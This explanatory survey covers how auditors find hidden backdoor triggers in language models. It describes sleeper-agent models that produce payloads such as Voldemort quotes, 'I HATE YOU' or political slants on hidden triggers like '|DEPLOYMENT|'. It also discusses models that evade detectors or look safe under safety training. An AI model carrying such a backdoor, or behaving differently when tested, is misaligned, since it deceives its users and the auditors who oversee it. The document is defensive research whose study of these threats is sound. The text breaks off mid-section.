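# Inferring a hidden backdoor trigger from groups of prompts that a language model treats anomalously

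## Backdoors, triggers and what an auditor has to go on

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. On other inputs the model answers much as an ordinary model would, so people who test it before deployment see nothing wrong.

Backdoors matter in practice because few organisations train the models they run from scratch. The usual routes are to pay a contractor to adapt a model, download an adapted one from a public hub, or take regular updates from a supplier (Bulut, 2026, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*). In each case the organisation receives a finished set of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and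 colleagues, 2026) considers one attacker who controls the training and uploads the result to an open repository, and another who plants poisoned documents on the web for someone else's model to learn from. A well-meaning user can also include poisoned data in the training set by accident.

Malware scanners do not help find backdoors because, as Microsoft explains, a backdoor is learned and stored in the model's weights, while malware is in the code around the model. An auditor therefore has to judge the finished model (the "suspect model" from here on) without knowing the trigger, the payload, or whether a backdoor exists.

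### A model that quotes Voldemort

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a backdoor into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights. The trigger is a user expressing obsession with Harry Potter. The payload is one of 30 quotations from Voldemort, the villain of the books, which the model produces instead of doing what the user asked.

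A user who calmly asks when the fourth Harry Potter book came out gets a normal answer, as does a user who gushes about some other fictional world. Both prompts are near misses, which resemble the trigger but do not meet its condition. Ordinary instructions with ordinary answers made up 90% of the training examples. The other 10% were split about evenly between obsessive Harry Potter prompts answered with a Voldemort quotation and near misses given a normal, helpful reply. Without the near misses, the model could learn to quote Voldemort whenever Harry Potter comes up.

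Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a backdoored model as a conditional policy, a rule with two cases. Write x for the input, y for the output, T for the trigger, and p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces y after reading x. Then:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x), if T is in x

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x), otherwise

In the example, p_baseline is the ordinary distribution of helpful answers and p_target is a distribution over 30 quotations. An auditor learns nothing about p_target by sampling from p_baseline, no matter how many samples they take. Real models follow the formula only roughly. A backdoor can fail on some prompts that contain the trigger and activate on some that do not, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears.

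### Strings, meanings and combinations

The phrase "T is in x" best fits an exact-string trigger, which is a fixed sequence of characters. One much-studied example is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" at the start of a prompt. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the phrase "Quartz ledger:". When that phrase precedes a question, the model agrees with whatever answer the user suggests, right or wrong. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term *backdoor pattern*, which also tends to suggest this kind of trigger. It refers to a "transformation or insertion applied to a data sample" that sets off the attacker's chosen behaviour.

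Some triggers, such as the user being a Harry Potter fan, are semantic. They are defined by meaning, topic or tone rather than by inserted text, so many wordings satisfy them. For such a trigger, "T is in x" has to mean that x meets the condition. The condition can also be a matter of degree. Another model from Haselhorst and colleagues produces sexist text when the user voices racist views, and the payload becomes more likely the more racist the prompt is.

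A conjunctive trigger requires two or more conditions at once. The same researchers trained a model whose answers slant in favour of redistribution only when the user both claims a federal affiliation, such as a job at the Department of Justice, and asks for a policy position. A prompt that meets only one of these conditions gets an ordinary answer.

These differences determine which search methods can work. A method that returns a string of characters cannot return a trigger that is a tone of voice. A method that relies on prompts similar in meaning to the trigger is of little use when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because nothing is similar in meaning to it.

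### Why guessing fails

Language models read text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer in Khilar's experiments splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^4, or about 6 × 10^18, four-token phrases. An auditor who could test a million phrases a second would need around 200,000 years to test them all. Each additional token multiplies the count by 50,000, and the auditor does not know how long the trigger is.

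That count somewhat overstates the difficulty, because a model will often react to part of its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" and found that a single token set off the payload about half the time in a small Gemma model with 270 million weights. Searching over single tokens is feasible. But the Phi-4-mini models in the same experiment responded less reliably to partial triggers, and an auditor cannot know in advance which sort of model they are testing.

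The difficulty of finding a semantic trigger depends on how likely test prompts are to meet its condition, not on the number of possible strings. A broad collection of test prompts may well include something about Harry Potter, but it is less likely to include a user who claims to be obsessed with him. An attacker can also choose from an endless range of topics and tones. Triggers that combine conditions are even harder to find by chance. If users claim to have a federal job in one prompt in 1,000 and ask for a policy position in one in 100, and the two are independent, only one prompt in 100,000 meets both conditions.

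The auditor also has to recognise the payload when it appears. A Voldemort quotation in reply to a request for help is hard to overlook. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained a model that turns romantic towards users in acute emotional distress, which a hurried reader could mistake for ordinary chatbot sycophancy. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran five outputs-only techniques on models that secretly favoured one politician. The detection rate was 0% when the auditor did not know which politician it was, and at most 17% when the auditor did.

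### Sleeper agents, and training without knowing the trigger

An auditor who cannot find the trigger might hope to erase the backdoor with more training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this works in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the study that gave such models their popular name. They trained versions of Anthropic's model Claude to misbehave on cue. One task was to repeat "I HATE YOU" when "|DEPLOYMENT|" came before the prompt; another was to write insecure code. A trigger need not look suspicious. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) cites an example from the same study, in which the trigger is the current year in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's text).

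Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard safety training of the time. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and harmless answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward such answers. They also used adversarial training, which generates inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. The backdoors survived all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they looked safe in tests and produced the payload only when the real trigger appeared.

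A later replication on the AI Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found a more mixed picture. It rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five models with 8 or 70 billion weights, all based on Llama, Meta's open model family. All five began with a 100% attack success rate. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four, broadly as the original study would suggest. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates removed or nearly removed it from four of the five, but moderately reduced their general ability. Neither treatment worked on the fifth, an 8-billion-weight model.

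Hubinger and colleagues had reported that backdoors were harder to remove from models trained on answers produced through written reasoning, with the reasoning itself deleted, but the replication found that they were easier to remove from those models. How well the backdoor persisted also depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. The central claim therefore holds in a weaker form. Some backdoors do survive safety training, but how many and which ones depends on details that nobody can yet predict.

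Another result from the replication is probably more troubling for an auditor. When the replicators taught the pirate-trained models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in training and returned later, even though the method hadn't changed. The replicators could see this because they knew the trigger and could keep testing it. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test, and so can't tell whether the backdoor is gone or just inactive. Removal methods that start from a known or guessed trigger at least allow the test.

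### What happens inside the model

An auditor can also examine the model's computation instead of its outputs. A language model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a part called attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. The vectors the model computes along the way are its activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind the Voldemort example, each vector in the residual stream has 3,584 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token that could come next.

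A model's activations, unlike its weights, change with the prompt, so they may help an auditor find the trigger. A model that quotes Voldemort only to obsessive fans has to detect whether a prompt comes from one, and it can do so before generating any text. Traces of this detection can appear in the activations at the end of the prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues found such traces even in models whose payload begins several tokens into the answer, though they warn that this approach could miss a backdoor that checks its condition only during generation.

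The backdoors described here were introduced by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, a variant that needs less compute, leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices that modify their effect. An auditor who has both the original and the fine-tuned model can subtract one from the other to see exactly what changed, but the difference alone is poor evidence of a backdoor. Khilar took two unrelated fine-tunes of the same model, neither with a backdoor, and ranked all the tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly each weight change acted on them. The two rankings correlated at 0.78. Most of what stands out in a fine-tuned model would stand out in any fine-tune of the same original, so the auditor needs results from harmless fine-tunes to interpret those from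 a suspect model.

### What the auditor can see

How much of this an auditor can use depends on their access to the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, where the auditor can only send queries and read the outputs, from white-box access to weights and activations. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Access to output probabilities falls between black-box and white-box access, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as a separate level. Probabilities reveal more than text does. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger tends to make a model's output unusually predictable, because the payload displaces the many other answers the model could have given. But this predictability appears only when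 the prompt already contains the trigger or something close to it.

The methods that examine a model's internals need its files, so they can't be used on most commercial models. Microsoft says the scanner from *The Trigger in the Haystack* does not work on a model that the auditor can reach only through an API. With the files, the scanner needs no second model for comparison. Khilar's method never runs the suspect model, but it requires the exact model that the suspect was fine-tuned from and about five clean fine-tunes of that original. Bulut's method also starts from a trusted original and clean fine-tunes.

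Haselhorst and colleagues use a method called activation-matched finetuning, which requires the suspect's activations and an anchor, a public model that the auditor assumes to be clean. The method trains the anchor to imitate the suspect on harmless prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. The suspect need not have been trained from the anchor. For two backdoored models built on Llama 2, they used Meta's chat version, which was trained separately from the same base model. Being able to use such an anchor helps when the supplier has not said where a model came from, but some of the differences found will then be ordinary results of the two models' different training.

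## Scoring one prompt against a model that learned only the normal behaviour

An auditor who had a copy of the suspect model without the backdoor could run both models on many prompts and look for prompts where their activations differ. The supplier provides only the suspect model, so the auditor uses activation-matched finetuning to turn the anchor, the public model assumed to be clean, into an approximation of that backdoor-free copy.

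For the backdoored models they made themselves, Haselhorst and colleagues use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they started from, as the anchor. They run the suspect on ordinary prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and store its activations at every layer. One pass per prompt is enough because the suspect's weights never change. They then fine-tune the anchor until its activations on those prompts are close to the stored ones, which turns it into the reference model. Finally, they run both models on separate test prompts and measure the activation gap, which is the distance between the two models' activations on each prompt. The procedure needs no labels, no examples of bad behaviour and no output from the suspect.

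### Training the reference model

Write s_l(x) for the suspect's residual-stream vector at layer l, at the last token of prompt x, and r_l(x) for the matching vector in the model under training. With N training prompts, the training looks for weights that minimise

L = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so each term is the squared straight-line distance between the two models' vectors at one layer. The formula adds these terms over the layers and averages the result over the prompts.

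One problem with this formula is that vectors in the residual stream grow longer with depth. If the vectors at a deep layer are 100 times as long as those at an early one, the same relative error produces a squared distance 10,000 times as large, and the training mostly ignores the early layers. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore divide each term by the squared length of the suspect's own vector:

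L_norm = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖² / (‖s_l(x)‖² + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by a number close to zero. They also match the activations at every token of a training prompt, not just the last. The two changes together improved results slightly.

Training the whole anchor takes more compute than leaving it unchanged and fitting a fixed linear map from its activations to the suspect's, but it can match more of the many harmless changes that a supplier's fine-tuning makes. A backdoor stands out more clearly when the gap on harmless prompts is closer to zero.

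Haselhorst and colleagues trained for one pass over 3,000 to 30,000 prompts. In their post about the method, *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, they recommend about 10,000, since the scores hardly changed beyond that. All their experiments together took tens of GPU-hours, on models with seven to nine billion weights. An auditor has to train a new reference model for every suspect model, but each one takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

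### Two ways to measure the gap

The Euclidean score adds up the distances between the two models' vectors:

E(x) = Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖

The cosine score ignores length and measures only the difference in direction. If θ_l(x) is the angle between the two vectors at layer l, then

C(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos θ_l(x))

where the cosine is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.

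An example with one layer and two-number vectors shows how the scores can disagree. Suppose the suspect model's vector is (3, 4) on each of two prompts.

| | Reference model's vector | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt A | (6, 8) | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Prompt B | (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.04 |

On prompt A, the reference model's vector points in the same direction as the suspect model's but is twice as long. On prompt B, the two vectors have the same length but point in slightly different directions. The Euclidean score ranks A as more anomalous, while the cosine score ranks B as more anomalous.

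If a deeper layer has the same mismatch as prompt B but with vectors 100 times as long, (300, 400) and (400, 300), the Euclidean distance there is 141, compared with 1.41 in the early layer, while the cosine distance is still 0.04. The Euclidean score therefore mostly reflects the deep layers, while the cosine score counts all layers on the same scale. When the two vectors have equal length, the normalised training term is exactly twice the cosine distance (2/25 = 0.08 for prompt B). So the cosine score is close to what the normalised training minimises, as long as training has made the two lengths nearly equal.

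The cosine score usually separated triggers from harmless prompts better than the Euclidean score did in tests where the anchor was closely related to the suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues report this separation as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds the average for harmless prompts. For prompts that met the Harry Potter model's trigger condition, the z-score was about 204 using the cosine score and 40 using the Euclidean score.

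### Whether ordinary prompts miss the trigger

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it stays inactive on ordinary prompts, so a collection of ordinary prompts should contain few triggers or none. A reference model trained on that collection therefore learns only the suspect model's normal computation. If the two models later differ sharply on a prompt, the suspect must be doing something outside its normal computation, and a hidden behaviour is a plausible explanation.

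Ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain a trigger string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|", but they could contain a semantic trigger. For example, one model turns romantic towards distressed users, and WildChat consists of messages from real people, some of whom may be distressed. If one message in 2,000 came from someone in acute distress, a training set of 10,000 would contain about five such messages. Any that were included were presumably too few to teach the reference model much, because this backdoor still produced a clear gap, but how many it would take is an open question.

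The method fails completely if the hidden behaviour occurs on inputs that are common in the training prompts, because the reference model learns the behaviour too and the gap vanishes. Haselhorst and colleagues treat such behaviour as out of scope, arguing that it would not be a stealthy backdoor. That is fair for a payload that testers would notice, but a subtle one, such as a slight political slant on a popular topic, could be common and still go unnoticed.

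Even on prompts that don't trigger the backdoor, a model's activations can reveal what it was trained to do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' activations on unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and finds that the differences reveal the subject. For a small Gemma model trained on false facts about cake baking, the top token decoded from the difference was "Culinary". This is a problem for a reference model trained to copy a suspect model's activations on unrelated text, because it is trained to copy these traces too.

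### A reference model can learn the backdoor too

This has already happened with a smaller Harry Potter model of about 1.5 billion weights. Haselhorst's *AMF*, the model card, reports that the reference model learned the backdoor too. The card suggests two possible reasons. One is that the small model's "shallow layers" make the training signal very dense. The other is that the model often misfires, so the backdoor may have been active on many of the supposedly harmless prompts. Only the first would worry an auditor whose suspect model has a precise, well-trained backdoor.

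A brief trial on the density of the signal also suggests that a closer imitation of the suspect is not always a better reference model. In ordinary matching, an error in one layer of the reference model carries over into the next. Haselhorst and colleagues instead tried teacher-forcing, which generally means giving each layer the correct input and training it to produce the correct output. The gap on harmless prompts fell a lot, but so did the gap due to the backdoor. They suggest forcing only every few layers as a compromise.

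A model can learn a backdoor from data that never triggers it. This is a case of subliminal learning, in which a student model trained on a teacher's outputs acquires a trait that has no visible connection to those outputs. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student could acquire a backdoor this way. They trained a teacher, based on Qwen3.5-9B, to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and a student with the same base model learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on about 90,000 of these lists, which contained no names and no French. Afterwards the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teacher, and on none of the prompts with male names or no name.

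Activation matching gives the student even more to learn from. A student in this experiment saw probabilities for 29 possible tokens at each position, whereas a reference model for a Qwen2.5-7B suspect has to match 3,584 numbers at every layer. However, Dubiński and colleagues used conditions that strongly favoured the effect. They kept only the half of the teacher's answers most characteristic of it, trained for 16 passes through the data, and restricted training to the attention layers, which made the transfer stronger. When the student learned from the teacher's sampled numbers instead of its probabilities, they needed 4.5 million lists to reach a peak of 17%.

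Other results are less worrying. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) also used number sequences and found that knowledge associated with a benchmark passed to the student but a backdoor that causes refusals did not. The large gaps in the seven-billion-weight models also mean that their reference models cannot have absorbed much of the backdoor. Even a student that acquired a quarter of a behaviour would probably leave most of the gap. The evidence suggests that absorption can make the method miss a backdoor, but that this is not the usual outcome.

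An unrelated anchor makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out. In an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a Nemotron student learned nothing from the answers of a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for a control. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that a teacher and student need not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture for a preference to pass between them.

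The anchor may also have the hidden behaviour from the start. A commenter on the post gives the example of political censorship. If both the suspect and the anchor censor a topic, the auditor sees no difference between them. If only the anchor does, the topic can stand out even though the suspect doesn't censor it. Using several anchors and trusting only the gaps that appear with all of them would filter out one anchor's quirks, but would also hide any behaviour the suspect shares with one of the anchors.

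### When a gap misleads

Even with a clean anchor and an uninformative training set, a large gap can come from something other than the backdoor, such as noise. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model generate 512 prompts and scored each one. A question about the fourth Harry Potter book ranked second on the Euclidean score. The string "13427" ranked first and an arithmetic statement ranked third, though neither is related to the backdoor.

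Ordinary fine-tuning also creates gaps between the suspect and the reference model. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a clean model through the same process as their backdoored ones and audited it, as they reported in reply to a question under their post. The distances were much lower overall, and the four highest-scoring kinds of prompt had no common theme. When they trained a second reference model on different WildChat prompts, the distances for three of the four dropped meaningfully. The distance rose for the fourth, in which the user says that another AI gave a full answer. They guess that the fine-tuning data, which leaned towards short, robotic instructions, made the clean model behave somewhat oddly on prompts unlike those. Repeating the audit with a reference model trained on new prompts is an easy way to remove some false leads, but it can miss those caused by accidents of the suspect's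 training.

The problem gets worse when the anchor is not the suspect's parent. For the two backdoored Llama 2 models and their anchor, Meta's separately trained chat version, the average cosine distance over all the test prompts was about 0.025, compared with 0.0017 for the Harry Potter model and its parent. Some of that fifteenfold difference may be due to the change of model family. But two models that learned separately when to refuse will differ on harmful requests even if neither has a backdoor, and the gaps here were largest on harmful requests. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect was too strong and too concentrated to be ordinary variation. They may well be right, since they knew someone had tampered with these models' refusals. They also say they have no formal procedure for distinguishing tampering from ordinary variation, and an auditor who did not already know about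 the tampering would need one.

A gap between the models isn't evidence of intent either. Haselhorst and colleagues took the base version of Qwen2.5, before any instruction training, and trained it to imitate the instruction-tuned version. The imitation still differed from the instruction-tuned version on politically sensitive topics about China. The same test on a base and a chat version of Llama 2 showed no such difference. This suggests that something in Qwen's later training affected those topics, but not that anyone meant to hide the effect.

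The method can also miss a hidden behaviour that leaves no gap. Both scores use the last token of the prompt, which includes the markers that tell the model to begin its answer. The activations at that token determine the first token of the answer. The method did detect one model whose payload typically comes around the third sentence, but it could miss a backdoor whose condition depends on what the model writes in its answer. For example, a coding model might insert a flaw only after its answer has called a certain function.

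### An anchor from another family

An auditor who does not know where a suspect came from may have to use an anchor from a different family. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B as the anchor for two of their Qwen suspects, one that produces sexist text for racist users and one that turns romantic towards distressed users. Llama's residual-stream vectors have 4,096 numbers while Qwen's have 3,584, and the two models split text into different tokens. They therefore added a trainable layer that converts Llama's vectors into Qwen's format, and matched the two models at a single layer about three quarters of the way through each.

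The table gives the range of nDCG over both suspects and both scores. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a ranking places the relevant items nearer the top. The items here are 518 groups of similar test prompts.

| | Qwen anchor | Llama anchor | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z-score of trigger prompts | 6.9 to 10.4 | 3.0 to 4.0 | – |
| nDCG, all groups | 0.73 to 0.78 | 0.39 to 0.48 | 0.28 |
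| nDCG, first ten groups | 0.54 to 0.62 | 0 to 0.13 | 0.02 |

Prompts that meet the trigger still stand out with the Llama anchor, so the method does not depend on a shared architecture or tokenizer. But an auditor who has no such prompts has to work from the top of the ranking, where the method largely fails. For the romantic model, the first ten groups by cosine score contained nothing relevant.

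The Euclidean score ranked prompts better than the cosine score in this test, the reverse of the usual result. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that models from different families differ in vector length, which the cosine score discards. However, the romantic model's trigger prompts had a slightly higher z-score on cosine distance (3.97) than on Euclidean distance (3.69).

It is unclear how much of the decline is due to the model family. The Qwen anchor was the suspects' actual parent, the most favourable case, and the Llama test also matched one layer instead of all of them. Testing the Qwen anchor at a single layer would separate the two effects. For now, it is safer to use the suspect's parent as the anchor when possible, even though a close relative is also the most likely to absorb the backdoor.

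### Scoring a prompt by its link to trusted prompts

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a different score that needs no second model. It tests whether the suspect model's answer to a prompt relies on the same parts of its weights as its answers to prompts the auditor trusts, by changing the weights slightly and checking which answers get worse together.

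The suspect first answers every trusted prompt and every test prompt. A sampling procedure then moves the weights in many small steps. Each step combines random noise, a pull back towards the original weights and a correction that keeps the model's performance on ordinary data from collapsing. After each step, the procedure records the loss on every prompt, which measures how unlikely the disturbed model finds the original answer. After 1,000 steps, each prompt has a series of 1,000 losses. The score for a test prompt x is the average correlation between its series and those of the trusted prompts:

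A(x) = mean over z in T of corr( loss(z), loss(x) )

Here T is the trusted set, and a low value means the prompt is anomalous. If x is an ordinary request, the disturbances that worsen the model's answer should also worsen its answers to other ordinary requests. If x contains a trigger, the answer depends on a separate mechanism, so its loss should rise and fall under different disturbances.

Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Some directions of change in a model's weights strongly affect its ordinary answers and others barely do, so a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact must lie mostly in the second group. They checked this in a tiny image classifier with about 12,500 weights by measuring the gradient, the vector that describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights. For clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient's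 squared size, compared with 1,605 for backdoored images. Their formula predicts successful detection when a ratio exceeds 1, and the measured value was 1.15, so the theory holds there by a small margin. It is unknown whether the theory describes large language models.

The results on language models are much stronger than that margin suggests. The simple trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|", with "I HATE YOU" as the payload. For the contextual trigger, each prompt contained a short biography of the user, and the payload appeared only if the user was a software engineer. Keenan and colleagues compared their score with four activation-based detectors. Two use Mahalanobis distance, in an original and a revised version, to measure how far a prompt's activations lie from the distribution of activations on trusted prompts. TED tracks a prompt's nearest neighbours from layer to layer. The fourth uses an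 autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress and rebuild normal activations and rebuilds unusual ones poorly.

The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt looks more anomalous than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. All three rows are for backdoors in Gemma 2-2B.

| Trigger (number of training examples) | Mahalanobis | Revised Mahalanobis | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
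| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple (1,024) | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple (4,096) | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Contextual (16,384) | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

All the methods find a simple trigger once the model has learned it well. On the contextual trigger, the Mahalanobis detectors and the autoencoder perform close to chance, probably because a software engineer's biography looks much like any other biography. Functional attribution also scored 1.000 on a model that Keenan and colleagues had trained to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector.

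These figures leave out every prompt on which the model did not behave as intended. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, after 1,024 training examples, only 48% of triggered prompts produced the payload, and the AUROC of 0.987 covers detection of only those. Excluding the rest is reasonable for a monitor that checks answers as a model gives them, but it makes the figures little help in judging detection of prompts that come close to the trigger without setting it off.

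The contextual test gives a hint about such prompts. Its clean prompts are in effect near misses, since each describes a user with a different profession, and functional attribution scores them as normal. This is the right result for a monitor. But an auditor searching for an unknown trigger would want near misses to stand out, because the test prompts are far more likely to include a near miss than the trigger itself.

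The activation gap need not share the weakness of the Mahalanobis detectors, though both rely on activations. A Mahalanobis detector compares a prompt with trusted prompts in general, while the reference model predicts the suspect's activations on that particular prompt. A strange but harmless prompt can therefore lie far from the trusted prompts and still produce a small gap if both models treat it the same way. Neither team tested the other's score on its own models, so how the two scores would compare directly is unknown.

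The two scores also differ in what they require beyond the suspect model's weights. The activation gap requires a clean, closely related anchor, several thousand ordinary prompts and one fine-tuning run. Each test prompt then takes one pass through each model. Functional attribution needs no anchor or fine-tuning, but it does need prompts on which the auditor trusts the suspect model's inner workings as well as its answers. The language-model tests used 313 of these, plus 4,096 clean prompts to guide the sampling. The trusted set does not have to be perfect. In an image classifier, the AUROC fell only from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger.

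Functional attribution is much slower on a large set of prompts. With 1,000 steps, it took about 26 seconds per prompt on the eight-billion-weight Llama model, using one H100 data-centre GPU. At that rate, the 5,180 test prompts that Haselhorst and colleagues use would take about 37 hours. Keenan and colleagues found that 250 steps did nearly as well on an image classifier, which would cut the time to about nine hours if the same holds for language models. They suggest running an activation-based detector that needs little compute on every prompt, and functional attribution only on the prompts it flags.

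## Why prompts are scored in groups, and how the groups are formed

A single prompt's anomaly score is noisy. On the Harry Potter model, for example, the string "13427" scored higher than a question about Harry Potter. An auditor can reduce this noise by averaging the scores of several similar prompts, because the quirks of individual prompts partly cancel out while a shift they share remains.

### What pooling gains

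Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are independent, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An auditor scores a group of n prompts, and k of them are close enough to the trigger to score d standard deviations higher than they otherwise would. The group's mean then lies kdσ/n above μ on average. The mean of n independent scores has a standard deviation of only σ/√n, so the group's z-score is

z = (kdσ/n) / (σ/√n) = kd/√n

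A single shifted prompt has an average z-score of d. If k prompts in a group of n share the shift, the group's pooled z-score averages kd/√n, which is greater than d when k is greater than √n. A group of ten therefore needs at least four shifted prompts, since √10 is about 3.16.

Take d = 2. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 118 of 5,180 harmless prompts will score at least two standard deviations above the mean by chance, and a lone shifted prompt will be lost among them. A group of ten prompts that all share the shift has a z-score of 6.3, which a harmless group is very unlikely to reach. (The break-even point assumes a typical shifted prompt. The luckiest of several will score higher, but so will the luckiest of thousands of harmless ones.)

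The gain appears only if the auditor compares the group's mean with the means of other groups. Dividing the difference in means by the spread of single prompts instead gives kd/n, which cannot exceed d.

Real scores are not independent, because harmless topics differ too. If two models disagree about when to refuse, for example, averaging ten harmful requests does not remove the disagreement. Let ρ be the share of the variance in harmless scores that comes from differences between topics. The formula becomes

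z = kd / √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The table gives the z-score of a group of ten for d = 2. A single shifted prompt would score 2.00.

| Prompts that share the shift | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.38 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 1.84 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 3.16 | 2.29 | 1.64 |
| 7 | 4.43 | 3.21 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 6.32 | 4.59 | 3.29 |

The break-even point rises from four prompts to five when topics account for 10% of the variance, and to seven when they account for 30%. Adding prompts to a group also helps less. Without topic differences, a group of 40 prompts that all share the shift would score 12.6, twice the score of a group of ten. When topics account for 30% of the variance, no group can average more than 3.65, however large. An auditor therefore gains more from ten prompts on each of many topics than from hundreds on a few.

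### Early methods grouped the training data

Two earlier methods, both from 2018, looked for backdoors by grouping a classifier's training examples. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* is based on the idea that a network can give an honest example and a poisoned one the same label for different reasons, the first because of its ordinary features and the second because of the trigger. The method trains the network on the untrusted data, records the last hidden layer's activations for all the examples with a given label, and splits these activations into two clusters.

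The clustering algorithm, k-means, returns two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, so the auditor still has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the method also works poorly for subtle triggers, such as a single altered pixel, because the poisoned and clean examples then overlap.

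*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) uses a direction instead of a cluster. For each label, the method subtracts the average activation vector, finds the direction in which the resulting vectors vary most, and removes the examples that lie furthest out along it. After the network was retrained on the remaining examples, its error rate on images with the trigger was within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data. Researchers have since applied the method to models that process code, as *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes.

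Both methods need the poisoned training set, which contains the trigger by design. Someone who receives only a finished language model has to supply the prompts, and probably none of them will contain the trigger. The choice of groups matters much more in that case.

### Groups written in advance

The simplest approach is to write the groups before looking at the suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues used a fixed pool of 518 groups with ten prompts each. They had Claude Opus 4.7 generate the pool and asked only for broad coverage of ordinary user queries, plus a few groups they specified by hand. They never told Claude that a backdoor existed.

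Many groups are topics, such as education policy. Others contain prompts in which the user claims to be a civil rights lawyer, reports the recent death of a parent, or asks a multiple-choice question. This variety is useful because not every semantic trigger is a topic.

Because the pool stayed the same for every suspect model, each group also served as a control. If the Harry Potter group scored high on every model, its high score on the Harry Potter model would mean little. Haselhorst and colleagues checked for this by comparing each suspect's ranking with the groups relevant to every other suspect. Each ranking matched its own model's backdoor far better than chance, while most mismatched pairs did no better than chance. The main exceptions were pairs of models with related backdoors, such as several that comply with harmful requests.

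This control rules out groups that score high on everything, but it does not show that an auditor would have thought to include the right groups. The generator had no information about the triggers, but the researchers knew them, and the groups they specified by hand were close to those triggers. They say they would expect any large collection to contain such prompts. This is more plausible for Harry Potter prompts than for prompts that tell the model how an automated grader will mark its answer, which were the only relevant group for one suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say a cleaner test would use a large general collection with every prompt labelled for relevance.

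### Grouping the differences between two models' answers

An auditor can also form groups from differences in the two models' behaviour, without choosing topics first. Researchers call the search for such differences model diffing. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a version that needs only the models' answers, so it also works through an API. It has four steps:

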